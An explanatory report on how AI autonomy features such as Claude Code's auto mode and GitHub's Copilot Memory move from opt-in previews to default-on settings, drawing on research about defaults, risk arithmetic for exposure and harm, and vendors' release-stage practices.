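# How AI autonomy features move from opt-in previews to default-on settings

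## What it means for an AI feature to be on by default

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding program, start in "auto mode" on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Claude Code used to ask the user before every file change and command. In auto mode, a second AI model checks those actions instead, and the ones it classes as safe go ahead.

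A default is the state a setting has when nobody has chosen one. Some designs have no default and require the user to pick a setting before going on, which is called active choice. A feature is opt-in if it stays off until a user or administrator turns it on, and default-on, or opt-out, if it stays on until one of them turns it off. A default change is the step from opt-in to default-on. When auto mode's default changed in August, the feature was nearly five months old and every customer could already turn it on, so the change mattered mainly to people who had left the setting alone.

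Auto mode is an autonomy feature, a product feature that lets an AI system do more without a person making a new decision. Most such features are forms of memory, automatic approval of actions, or agent modes.

### Tool calls and agents

A language model produces text. It can affect things outside the conversation only through tools, which are programs that a developer has connected to it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term "tool call" for a model response that requests the use of a tool. Its examples include tools for fetching the weather, reading a customer's account details and refunding a lost order. Software around the model receives the request, runs the tool and passes the result back.

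That software can pause and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the AI system takes it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It does not prescribe how to ask, so each product's designers decide when the user sees a prompt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A chatbot answers and then waits, while an agent, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains, works in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until the task is done or it needs a person. An agent given photographs of receipts from a business trip might read each one, pull out the amount and the vendor, choose a category and file the claim. If the expense system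 flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent might stop and ask whether to look up the company's policy.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment in which it runs, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model. A rule that the agent must get the user's confirmation before filing a claim is part of the harness. If the vendor removes that rule, the agent files claims without asking, even though the model hasn't changed.

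### Three kinds of autonomy feature

Memory lets an AI system keep information from one session and use it in later ones, without asking the user each time what to keep. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes a version for programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Copilot agents store facts about a project, such as its coding conventions and the dependencies between its files. A fact that one agent stores while writing code can affect how another reviews that code. These memories apply only within one project and expire after 28 days. GitHub later added individual users' preferences, such as communication style, which carry over between projects. A stored fact can alter what an agent does weeks later, although storing it changes nothing outside the product.

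Automatic approval lets an AI act without asking the user, though software may still check its actions. Products offer several levels of it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. The strictest for everyday work is Manual mode, in which Claude Code can read files without asking but needs permission for most other things. Another mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands, including deletion, within the user's working folder. Auto mode lets it do nearly everything without asking, subject to a check by a second model. The "bypassPermissions" mode removes that check too, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. One argument for automatic approval is that people who see many prompts get into the habit of approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

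Agent modes turn a product that answers questions into one that carries out tasks, so the user sets a goal and the system picks the steps. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which catalogued 30 agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) noted that ChatGPT offers a single interface for everything from answering questions to acting autonomously on websites. Its users may not foresee which request will lead to an action with real consequences, although ChatGPT asks for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout.

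### Five levels of autonomy

These features do different things, but all of them reduce the user's part in the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level on its scale after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the product must have |
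|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | The agent acts only when invoked or approved |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can edit its work | Either side can hand over control; both see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and preferences when the agent consults | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
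| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can adjust |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent would handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at different levels of autonomy. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At level 4, the agent searches, picks datasets and analyses them alone, and turns to the user only for something like a password or to confirm the format of the final report. At level 5, the user receives a finished report and cannot steer the work along the way.

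The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every version of the example, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day unsupervised. The distinction matters to anyone judging a default change, because a vendor can make a default more consequential without changing it, by connecting a new tool.

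Usage data provide some evidence that autonomy can change independently of capability. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone would be expected to cause a jump at each new release. This evidence is indirect, since the number of users was growing fast and their habits may have changed too.

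In Claude Code, changing one setting changes the user's role. In Manual mode, the user approves each edit and command. In auto mode, the user mostly watches the same model work on the same files, so the role moves from approver towards observer. Feng and colleagues define an observer strictly, as someone who has only an off switch, whereas a user in auto mode can still interrupt, answer questions or return to Manual mode with a keystroke. The permission prompts also return if the checking model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Manual mode requires more approvals than level 4 on their scale, where the user hears only about obstacles and consequential actions. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, which predates auto mode, rates the product from level 1 to level 4 depending on the mode. A single autonomy rating for a whole product is therefore of little use unless it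 specifies the settings.

### Release stage and default state

A feature is on by default if it runs for people who did nothing to enable it. This is separate from its release stage, which reflects how finished the vendor considers it. In a preview, also called a beta, the vendor offers the feature before fully supporting it. At general availability, the vendor fully supports the feature and offers it to all eligible customers. A feature can be on or off by default at either stage, as two products show.

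| | Off by default | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Preview** | Claude Code's auto mode, March 2026 | GitHub's Copilot Memory for individual paid plans, March 2026 |
| **General availability** | Claude Code's auto mode, July 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans, August 2026 |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a "research preview" for Team customers, who had to start the program with a special option before they could select it. Auto mode became generally available on July 10, but Manual mode remained the default until auto mode replaced it five weeks later.

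In December 2025, GitHub offered Copilot Memory to Pro and Pro+ users as a preview they could turn on in their settings (*Copilot memory early access for Pro and Pro+*, 2025). Eleven weeks later, in March 2026, GitHub turned it on for everyone on those plans, though it was still a preview. Its users were then no longer just volunteers who had accepted some flaws, as the word "preview" suggests.

Vendors often use a staged rollout for either kind of step, giving the change to a growing share of users while watching the results. Some also keep a holdback group on the old setting to measure the effect of the new one.

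### Four layers of "on"

"On" is itself ambiguous, and an announcement that a feature is now on for everyone can refer to any of four conditions.

A feature is available if the vendor, the customer's plan and the customer's organisation all allow it. Auto mode works only with supported models, and an administrator can disable it. Anthropic can also turn it off temporarily from its own servers.

A feature is visible if users come across it in their ordinary work. In a terminal, the text window where many programmers use Claude Code, a key combination cycles through the modes, including auto mode wherever it is available. The riskier bypassPermissions mode appears in the cycle only after the user has requested it through a launch option or a settings file. A vendor can make a feature more visible without changing its default. For example, Claude Code now adds an option to many permission prompts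 that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode.

Enabled means that the setting is active in the current session. This is the layer that the August change altered.

The last layer is acting without a new instruction or approval from the user. A feature can be enabled without doing this. In auto mode, Claude Code still stops to ask before any action the user has listed as always needing approval, while even in Manual mode it reads files without asking. Staufer and colleagues describe business products that go much further, with agents that start work when an email arrives or a database record changes and no person involved in the task.

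In September 2026, a programmer at a company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have auto mode available and visible, but every new session started in Manual mode. Auto mode was "on" in the sense that it was available, but not in the sense that sessions started in it. By late November, the built-in starting mode was auto on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do automated runs with no person at the keyboard.

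### Who holds the setting

The vendor, the user and the administrator of a tenant (one organisation's account in a cloud service) can each have some control over the same feature. In Anthropic's Claude Code, settings that an administrator deploys take priority, followed by options typed at launch, a person's own settings for one project, settings that a project's whole team shares, and the person's general settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* mentions a few security-sensitive exceptions in which a stricter choice at a lower level still applies. The vendor's built-in default has the lowest priority, but it determines whether the feature is on for everyone who has no setting at any of these levels.

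An administrator can set a default mode without restricting employees to it. If sessions start in Manual by default, employees can still switch to auto mode later unless the administrator disables auto mode.

If a project file sets the mode to auto, Claude Code ignores that setting and uses the built-in default, skipping the user's general settings. Under these rules, where the built-in default is auto, a user who has chosen Manual mode for all work would still start in auto mode in that project.

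GitHub's default for Copilot Memory depends on who holds the setting. GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for your personal account* explains that memory is on for people who pay for their own plan and for employees whose organisation has allowed it, and that both can turn it off. For organisations, the policy is disabled by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026).

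A missing setting doesn't show whether a user prefers the default or has never considered the alternative. Some Claude Code users had presumably thought about automatic approval, preferred Manual mode and saw no need to save a setting that was already in force. Others had never heard of it. Neither group had a saved setting, so Anthropic moved both to auto mode, with a notice in the first session that started in that mode. It left people alone if they had pinned a default, and it asked some of those with a different saved setting whether they wanted to switch.

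An opt-in preview reaches people who wanted it, and they tend to know it is running. Turning the feature on by default adds people who never asked for it, and can greatly increase exposure, meaning the number of users or AI actions subject to the feature. Reviewers have to decide whether the new default is acceptable for people who will never choose a setting, given everything the system may then do without asking them.

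## How many people a default moves, and what that does to risk

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a US company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically, though employees could still leave. Their figures show participation among new employees rising from 37% to 86%, an increase of nearly 50 percentage points. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) instead describes employees as 50% more likely to take part when enrolment is the default.

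### Consent to organ donation

Two years later the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries' rules on organ donation. They counted registered donors in opt-in countries and everyone who had not refused in opt-out countries. Consent ranged from 4% to 28% in the four opt-in countries and from 86% to nearly 100% in the opt-out ones.

Countries differ in more than their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. Each participant imagined moving to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status with a mouse click. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to be one. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed.

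The third group, who had to decide for themselves, matters most for judging a default change. People with the opt-out default had about the same results as this group, so in this case the opt-in default was the one that kept people's choices from matching their preferences. A jump in use after a default change therefore doesn't prove that the vendor has pushed people into something they would refuse, or that they want the feature. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison group that has to choose.

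Consent also differs from donation. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised actual donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. That gain is modest compared with the gap of nearly 60 percentage points in consent. Families can object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use an organ. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services. Similarly, an AI agent mode that is on by default does nothing for a user who never gives it a task.

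### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out designs, covering 73,675 people. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so that studies measuring different things could be compared. The average effect was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons where people either accepted or declined an option, the opt-out design raised acceptance by an average of 27 percentage points.

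The results varied widely around that average. Opt-out designs produced a statistically significant increase in 46 of the comparisons, no significant difference in ten, and a significant decrease in two. Chance variation between samples accounts for only about 2% of the spread, so the true effect must differ a lot between settings. The effect was larger in decisions about buying products and services, and apparently smaller in environmental ones. Applying the 27-point average to a new AI feature is therefore a guess, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who design choices often misjudge how strong a default will be.

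### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are a type of nudge, a technique that changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and reports an average effect size of 0.43, corrected from 0.45. Defaults had a larger effect than most nudges, at 0.62.

These averages are too high if researchers tend to publish their successes and not their failures. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias and calculated that a moderate amount would lower the average to 0.31. Severe bias would lower it to nearly zero, but they thought the data only partly supported assuming bias that strong.

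Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2022. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of publication bias and estimated an average effect of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got estimates between -0.01 and 0.08.

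Neither reply shows that defaults don't work. Maier and colleagues found clear evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information or help people carry out their intentions. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their estimate was 0.12, and the data fitted an effect about as well as no effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect. In a later reply to critics, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they stressed that "no evidence for" nudging is a weaker claim than "evidence against" it. Szaszi and colleagues went further, naming defaults as an exception to their scepticism, though they relied on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

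Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their meta-analysis for missing studies. The checks suggested that, if anything, large effects were under-reported, and filling the apparent gap raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They acknowledge that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. A plausible reason for the pattern is that many researchers may not bother to run a study on defaults because the answer is already known, as Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn suggest in *Meaningless Means #1* (2022).

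Their main objection is to the averages themselves, corrected or not. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the largest effect on food choices, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it started serving bigger portions. The smallest came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. A number halfway between the two would not help predict what either kind of change will do elsewhere.

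The debate over whether nudges work has continued. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of nudges was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work. In contrast, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages of 2022 to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Under that assumption, a mean near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the observed results are positive. The mismatch could arise because researchers left a great many negative results unpublished, as the models assume, but the data would also fit mostly small positive effects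 with a few large ones.

The evidence still best supports a real and often large effect for defaults specifically, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect size of 0.58 from 14 observations, with a confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00. A measurement from the product in question would be more useful than any of these averages.

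### Why people keep a default, and when they don't

Researchers have proposed three reasons people keep defaults. The first is effort, because changing a default means finding the setting and making a decision. The second is implied endorsement, since people may take the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is that the default serves as a reference point. People judge the alternatives against it, and they tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

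To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how likely each study's design was to trigger each cause. Defaults had larger effects in studies where the raters saw a role for endorsement or the reference point. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence about real products because the studies hardly varied in how hard it was to opt out. In practice, the difficulty can vary widely. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

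The causes also suggest when a default will fail. A default loses its value as advice if people distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which distrust weakened the effect of defaults. They also suggest that firm preferences may explain why defaults have smaller effects on environmental decisions. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they have been told about the nudge. If that holds for software, a notice announcing a new default will not by itself weaken the default's effect, even when users read it.

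A vendor that changes a default for existing customers also changes their reference point. Someone used to approving each command may at first see automatic approval as a change. After some weeks they are used to it, and going back to prompts would feel like a change too.

### Defaults in software

*Influencing Software Usage* cites a report by Netscape, a leading browser company of the 1990s, that 40% of visitors to its website came because they had never changed their browser's home page. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on secure default settings, cites work reporting that some or most people never change a default configuration, but it also cites a case in which people often changed the default settings of their wireless networks.

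Figures like these don't isolate the default's effect on behaviour, but an experiment can. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports one that varied the design of website requests for permission to track visitors. Setting the default towards refusal cut the odds of agreeing roughly in half (odds ratio 0.47). Making one of the choices harder to reach had a somewhat larger effect (0.38), and visual styling had no detectable effect.

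The most contested evidence comes from search engines. In the US government's competition case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta noted that 80% of people who use Microsoft's Edge browser search with Bing, its default, and concluded that the default drives searches to Bing. Reason Foundation's *Default settings don't drive search engine queries* objects that the court drew a general conclusion about users from a single piece of evidence. Edge users have not installed another browser, so they may be unusually content with Microsoft's products, unusually passive, or both.

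In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) designed a field experiment that could separate those explanations. They recruited 2,354 desktop search users in the United States and tracked their searches through a browser extension for about two months.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it. Only 1.1% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing, which suggests that nearly all of them preferred Google, or at least thought they did. Of the Bing users, 16% switched to Google. Some people had therefore been using Bing out of inertia, but most Bing users stayed with it when they had to choose.

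Another group was offered $10 to make a different search engine their default for two days, after which they could do as they liked. Of the Google users, 81% accepted. Bing still had 66% of their searches one week after the switch and 46% after two months.

Many Google users who would almost never have picked Bing stayed with it once it was their default. When the researchers asked why, 35% of those who had stayed said that they preferred Bing, which suggests they had found it better than they expected, while 44% showed inertia, saying that they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that the burden of switching was negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. An easily reached off switch would do little for such people, because they never think to look for it.

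The same model suggests that if Bing became the default in every browser, its market share would rise by 40 percentage points and users would be worse off by the equivalent of about $71 each per year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less. The participants were better educated and better off than US adults in general, and those who accepted $10 may have cared less than the rest about which search engine they used. Users can also judge a search engine's quality at every search, whereas the main fault of an autonomy feature may be a rare accident, which they would be slower to learn about from experience.

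### Firefox's AI switch

Mozilla has published some of the few opt-out figures for AI features. After users protested its AI plans, it added a settings page to its Firefox browser, called AI Controls, where they can turn off some or all of the browser's AI. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports that in the months after the launch about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. Users were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, while most people found translation useful.

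Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* lists three states for AI features: "Available" means that a person can see and use the feature, "Enabled" that they have opted in, and "Blocked" that the feature is hidden and unusable. A person who never opened the settings page might have several AI features available and use none of them. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* describes the remaining 96% or so of users as having "left everything on". These people did not block anything, but the figure does not show how many of them use AI.

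Nor can the figures separate contentment from inertia. The share of users who opt out is the product of two numbers:

**share who opt out = share who would prefer the feature off × share of those people who act on it**

An opt-out rate of 1% could mean that 1% of users objected and all of them opted out, or that 20% objected and one in twenty of them opted out. In the second case, 19% of all users would have objected without opting out. Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading the result as love of AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

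A vendor could find out more by making a random sample of users choose, as Allcott and colleagues did, and comparing their choices with everyone else's settings. If 1% of the sample turned the feature off, the low opt-out rate would reflect what users wanted. If 20% did, most users who would have refused the feature would still have it on.

### From more users to more harm

A default change can affect risk by changing how many people have a feature turned on. In a hypothetical product with 10 million users, 4% of them, or 400,000, turn on an autonomy feature during its preview. The vendor then turns it on for everyone, and 3% opt out. The feature is now on for 9.7 million people, about 24 times as many as before.

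Harm depends on what the feature does for those people as well as on their number. Early users tend to be keener than later ones, so suppose that the feature took 20 actions a week for each volunteer and takes an average of 5 for each user after the change. The weekly total still rises from 8 million actions to 48.5 million, about sixfold. Expected harm is then a simple product:

**expected harm per week = users × actions per user × expected harm per action**

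If one action in 100,000 did damage during the preview, there were 80 harmful actions a week. At the same rate, there will be 485 a week after the change. To keep the number at 80, the vendor would have to cut the rate about sixfold, to one in 606,000. If it only halved the rate, it could truthfully say the feature was twice as safe per action, but there would still be about three times as many harmful actions a week as during the preview.

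The result depends on how many people keep the default, which the studies above leave uncertain. The table fixes the average after the change at 5 actions a week and varies the number of people who have the feature on.

| Case | Users with the feature on | Increase in users | Actions per week | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, 4% opt in | 400,000 | | 8 million | |
| Default adds 27 percentage points | 3.1 million | 7.8 times | 15.5 million | 1.9 times |
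| Default-on, 30% opt out | 7 million | 17.5 times | 35 million | 4.4 times |
| Default-on, 3% opt out | 9.7 million | 24 times | 48.5 million | 6.1 times |

The second case uses the average from Jachimowicz and colleagues. That average is probably too low for a setting most users never see, because people in many of the underlying experiments saw the question directly.

Among the default-on cases, raising the opt-out rate from 3% to 30% reduces the number of users by less than a third. The opt-in rate before the change matters far more. If 4% of people already used the feature, the number of users can grow at most 25-fold, compared with 2.5-fold if 40% already used it. A reviewer who can get only one figure from the vendor should therefore ask what share of people turned the feature on during the preview.

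Rare failures also appear more often. A fault that occurs once in 50 million actions would appear about every six weeks during this preview, when it might well escape notice, and about once a week after the change. Some faults don't occur at random, though. A faulty update that makes the feature delete the wrong files can affect at once nearly everyone who has the feature on, so the harm in the worst week grows with the number of users even if the average week is acceptable.

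The formula treats harm per action as a single number, although publishing a password can do far more harm than deleting a scratch file. The number could fall after a default change because the new users give the system less consequential work. It could also rise if they are less able to spot and undo mistakes. The vendor has to measure it again among the new users, since the number for those who opted in may not apply to them.

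### What users did before

So far the calculation includes only harm done through the feature. Before the change, the new users may have been doing the same work in another way that also caused accidents. The effect of the default change on total harm is the harm from the new practice minus the harm from the old one.

In the example, suppose the 400,000 volunteers carry on as before, so the other 9.3 million users account for 40.5 million of the weekly actions. Suppose also that those users previously did all of that work by a method that caused harm in 1.5 of every 100,000 actions, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the feature. Before the change, their old method caused about 608 harmful actions a week and the volunteers' use of the feature caused 80, for a total of 688. After the change, the total is 485. Total harm to users therefore falls by about 30%, even though harm done through the feature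 rises sixfold.

This gain depends on the feature replacing old work. Automation also leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped, so a feature can be safer per action than the practice it replaces and still add to total harm. If only half of the 40.5 million actions replace earlier work, the total rises from about 384 to 485, an increase of 26%. At these rates, at least two-thirds of the new users' actions must replace the riskier method before total harm falls.

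The comparison also has to reflect how the people moved by the default change were working before it. In Claude Code, some programmers in Manual mode read each permission prompt, and others approve them out of habit. Automatic checking might protect the habitual approvers better than their own approvals did, and the careful readers worse. Programmers who launch the program in bypassPermissions mode, with no checks at all, would probably gain the most from auto mode, but the change does not move them because a launch option overrides the built-in default. It could prevent harm from unchecked use only by keeping people who are tired of prompts from switching to bypassPermissions later. Estimating the benefit therefore requires knowing how many people in Manual mode were reading the prompts, how many were approving them unread, and how many were about to switch to bypassPermissions.

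## How features pass from preview to general release

A vendor can start collecting figures like these well before it changes a default, because most features reach a small group of users before a larger one. Several software companies publish definitions of these release stages, including what they check and promise at each one.

### From first trial to removal

A vendor's own employees usually use a new feature first. GitLab, which makes software for managing programming projects, calls this "Customer Zero". Its *Support for features in different stages of development* lets staff try experimental features to check the engineering. If a feature affects a company-wide process, such as access management, it requires engineering and security leaders to document that they accept the risk.

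The next stage is private preview. Microsoft's *Infrastructure Lifecycle FAQ*, which covers the Azure cloud service, describes it as invitation-only, for customers with a specific use to test, such as how the feature performs at scale or works with other systems. The feature may be unfinished and typically has no service-level agreement (SLA), a contract in which the vendor commits to a standard such as the percentage of time a service will work. GitHub does not announce its private previews publicly.

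A public preview is open to most or all customers. On Azure, customers opt in through the service's website, according to Microsoft's *Understand Azure preview features*. Google Cloud makes no SLA or support commitments for previews and intends them for test environments unless it states otherwise. It says they last about six months on average. GitHub warns in its licence terms that pre-release software may delete or corrupt a customer's data, and that GitHub may change or withdraw the software without notice.

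Some previews last for years. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, gives the example of Azure Internet Analyzer, which entered public preview in November 2019. The firm's analyst Rob Sanfilippo suggests that important customers may already rely on a feature that Microsoft isn't comfortable supporting for everyone.

Google Cloud, Microsoft and GitHub all consider a feature ready for production use when it reaches general availability. Support and any applicable service-level agreement begin at that point. GitHub's *Exploring early access releases with feature preview* adds that the feature is fully tested.

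A vendor that later wants to remove a feature usually deprecates it first, which means the feature still works but the vendor advises customers to move to something else. Microsoft typically gives at least 12 months' notice before it retires an Azure feature, making it unavailable.

Google Cloud, Microsoft and GitHub tell customers what to expect at each stage, but do not say in their definitions who approves the move to the next one. At GitLab, a vice president must approve any experiment that moves to beta without meeting the beta requirements, and the company's top executives must approve exceptions for general availability. Those requirements include a completed security review and audit logs that show who did what and when.

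GitLab's teams also apply an "incident response test". They imagine that the feature is already generally available and that a known risk has come true. If the company would declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready.

### Flags, staged rollouts and holdback groups

Vendors can move a feature between stages without releasing new software each time because they build it with a feature flag. Hodgson (2017) describes the technique in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. Developers keep both the old and the new behaviour in the program, which checks the flag and runs one or the other. The result can depend on the user, so staff might get the new behaviour while customers keep the old one. If the flag is stored on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change a default for millions of people by editing one value, and can change it back as quickly.

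Flags also make staged rollouts possible. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method from the ride-hailing company Uber. Their example runs for five days:

| Day | Users with the new feature | Comparison group without it | Users outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
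| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Software keeps comparing the two groups on measures such as successful logins, orders and app crashes. If it finds a significant difference, it alerts the developer, and either the developer or the system can turn the feature off for everyone. An ordinary statistical test would raise too many false alarms if the software ran it every hour, so Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

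The comparison group disappears on day 5, so the vendor can no longer detect slow effects. To keep that ability, a vendor can stop the rollout at, say, 95% and leave the other 5% on the old setting for some months as a holdback group. If people gradually stop checking an agent's work, for instance, the resulting harm would appear as a widening gap between the two groups.

Zhao and colleagues designed their rollout to detect regressions, where something works worse than before. An agent that sends the wrong file to a client without crashing would pass every check in their example. GitLab's checklist for one flag rollout has a similar emphasis and requires a developer to stay available for at least two hours after each change in production. Two hours may be enough to notice an outage, but a user may take weeks to discover that an agent misfiled a document. For an autonomy feature, the vendor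 also has to measure harm and wait long enough for reports to arrive.

### Chrome's "intent to ship"

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, conducts much of its approval process in public. Chromium's *Launching Features* covers features that websites can use, and a new one goes through these steps:

1. The developers publish an explanation of what the feature is for and email an "intent to prototype" to a public mailing list. They add the code behind a flag.
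2. Website developers can turn on the flag and try the feature. Other browser makers and a standards group review the design.
3. The team can run a trial on live websites if one of Chromium's "API owners", a group of senior reviewers, approves. The first trial can last for up to six browser releases.
4. The team emails an "intent to ship". Once three API owners approve, it may enable the feature by default.
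5. If the new default holds, typically for two releases, the team deletes the unused code and the flag.

A Chrome team also needs approval and a stated reason to test on 1% of ordinary users, who run the stable version, and three approvals to test on more. Removing an established feature also takes three approvals. In 2023 Stenback announced on the project's mailing list that proposals would also go through separate reviews for privacy, security, business customers, debugging and testing.

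Reviewers in this process approve the default itself, but their criteria are of limited use for autonomy features. According to Chromium's *Blink Values in Practice*, API owners weigh the benefit to the web against the risk that sites will break or browsers will behave differently. The process also exempts changes that website developers would not notice, so an AI assistant in the browser's own menus could fall outside it. Chrome has a separate launch review for features with security, privacy, legal or interface implications.

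### Whether the criteria mention the default

Google Cloud, Microsoft and GitHub's criteria for general availability cover reliability, support and completeness, but not whether a feature will be on by default. When Google Cloud reduced its release stages to two, it said that a product's stage indicates its readiness for production, supportability, polish and price (Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020)). A feature can therefore meet every criterion while it is opt-in, and the vendor can later turn it on for everyone without checking it against the criteria again.

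GitLab requires experiments and betas to be off until an authorised user turns them on. Under such a rule, GitHub would have needed an exception to turn on Copilot Memory for individual subscribers during its preview. GitLab sets no equivalent condition for turning a feature on by default once it is generally available.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across groups of computers, turns most of its beta features on by default. Under its *KEP-5241* (2025), before a feature is turned on by default, it must meet all its functional, security, monitoring and testing requirements, and its developers must have fixed every known gap. To move the feature from beta to general availability, they then only need to resolve the problems users found during the beta.

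The argument for this rule is that a default-on feature runs in every production system whose administrator hasn't changed the setting, and administrators can't realistically be expected to track each feature's stage. The first default-on release must also include a way to turn the feature off. According to the proposal, the rule may slow new features down, but only if developers had previously been turning on features they knew to be incomplete.

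Kubernetes' requirements are technical. They would catch a memory feature that loses data, but they don't test whether users who never chose the feature understand what it stores. The rule is useful for AI products because the full review happens before more users are exposed to the feature.

### Three routes to default-on

A feature can be turned on by default when it reaches general availability. In Chrome, for example, approval to ship a feature is also approval to enable it. Kubernetes keeps entirely new APIs off until they are stable, then turns them on by default. One review can then cover both the release and the default setting, provided the reviewers consider the people who will never choose a setting.

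Vendors can also announce the new default separately, as Anthropic did five weeks after Claude Code's auto mode became generally available. *AI Assistant* (2026), from the business file storage and sharing company Egnyte, introduced an agent mode on March 25, 2026. The mode can run several searches in a row, connect to outside services such as Gmail and automate tasks across them. Egnyte planned to finish rolling it out to customers with its AI add-on by March 31, and enabled it by default on April 8, two weeks after introducing it.

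Egnyte described the change in its release notes as a convenience, since users would no longer have to turn the mode on. The notes list the change between a new model and some minor fixes, and they include no results from the first two weeks. On May 27, Egnyte made the mode's connections to outside services part of the ordinary assistant, so users no longer had to enable a separate mode to use them. Administrators still approve those connections, which limits what the agent can reach.

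The remaining route is for the vendor to retire the alternative. *Migrating Generative AI features to AI Agents* describes this change in Oracle's sales software, where functions such as drafting an email run on written prompts. In release 26C, customers can run these functions on "workflow agents" by turning on a setting that is off by default. Oracle plans to deprecate the prompts and lists the change as no longer optional from the next release, 26D.

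The agents are off by default in 26C, so an administrator who checks only that setting might conclude that nothing has changed. Customers have one release to test the agents, and those who have edited their prompts must make the corresponding changes in the new system. For its human-resources software, Oracle's *Deprecation of AI Configurator and Transition to AI Agent Studio* tells customers to re-create and revalidate their edited prompts.

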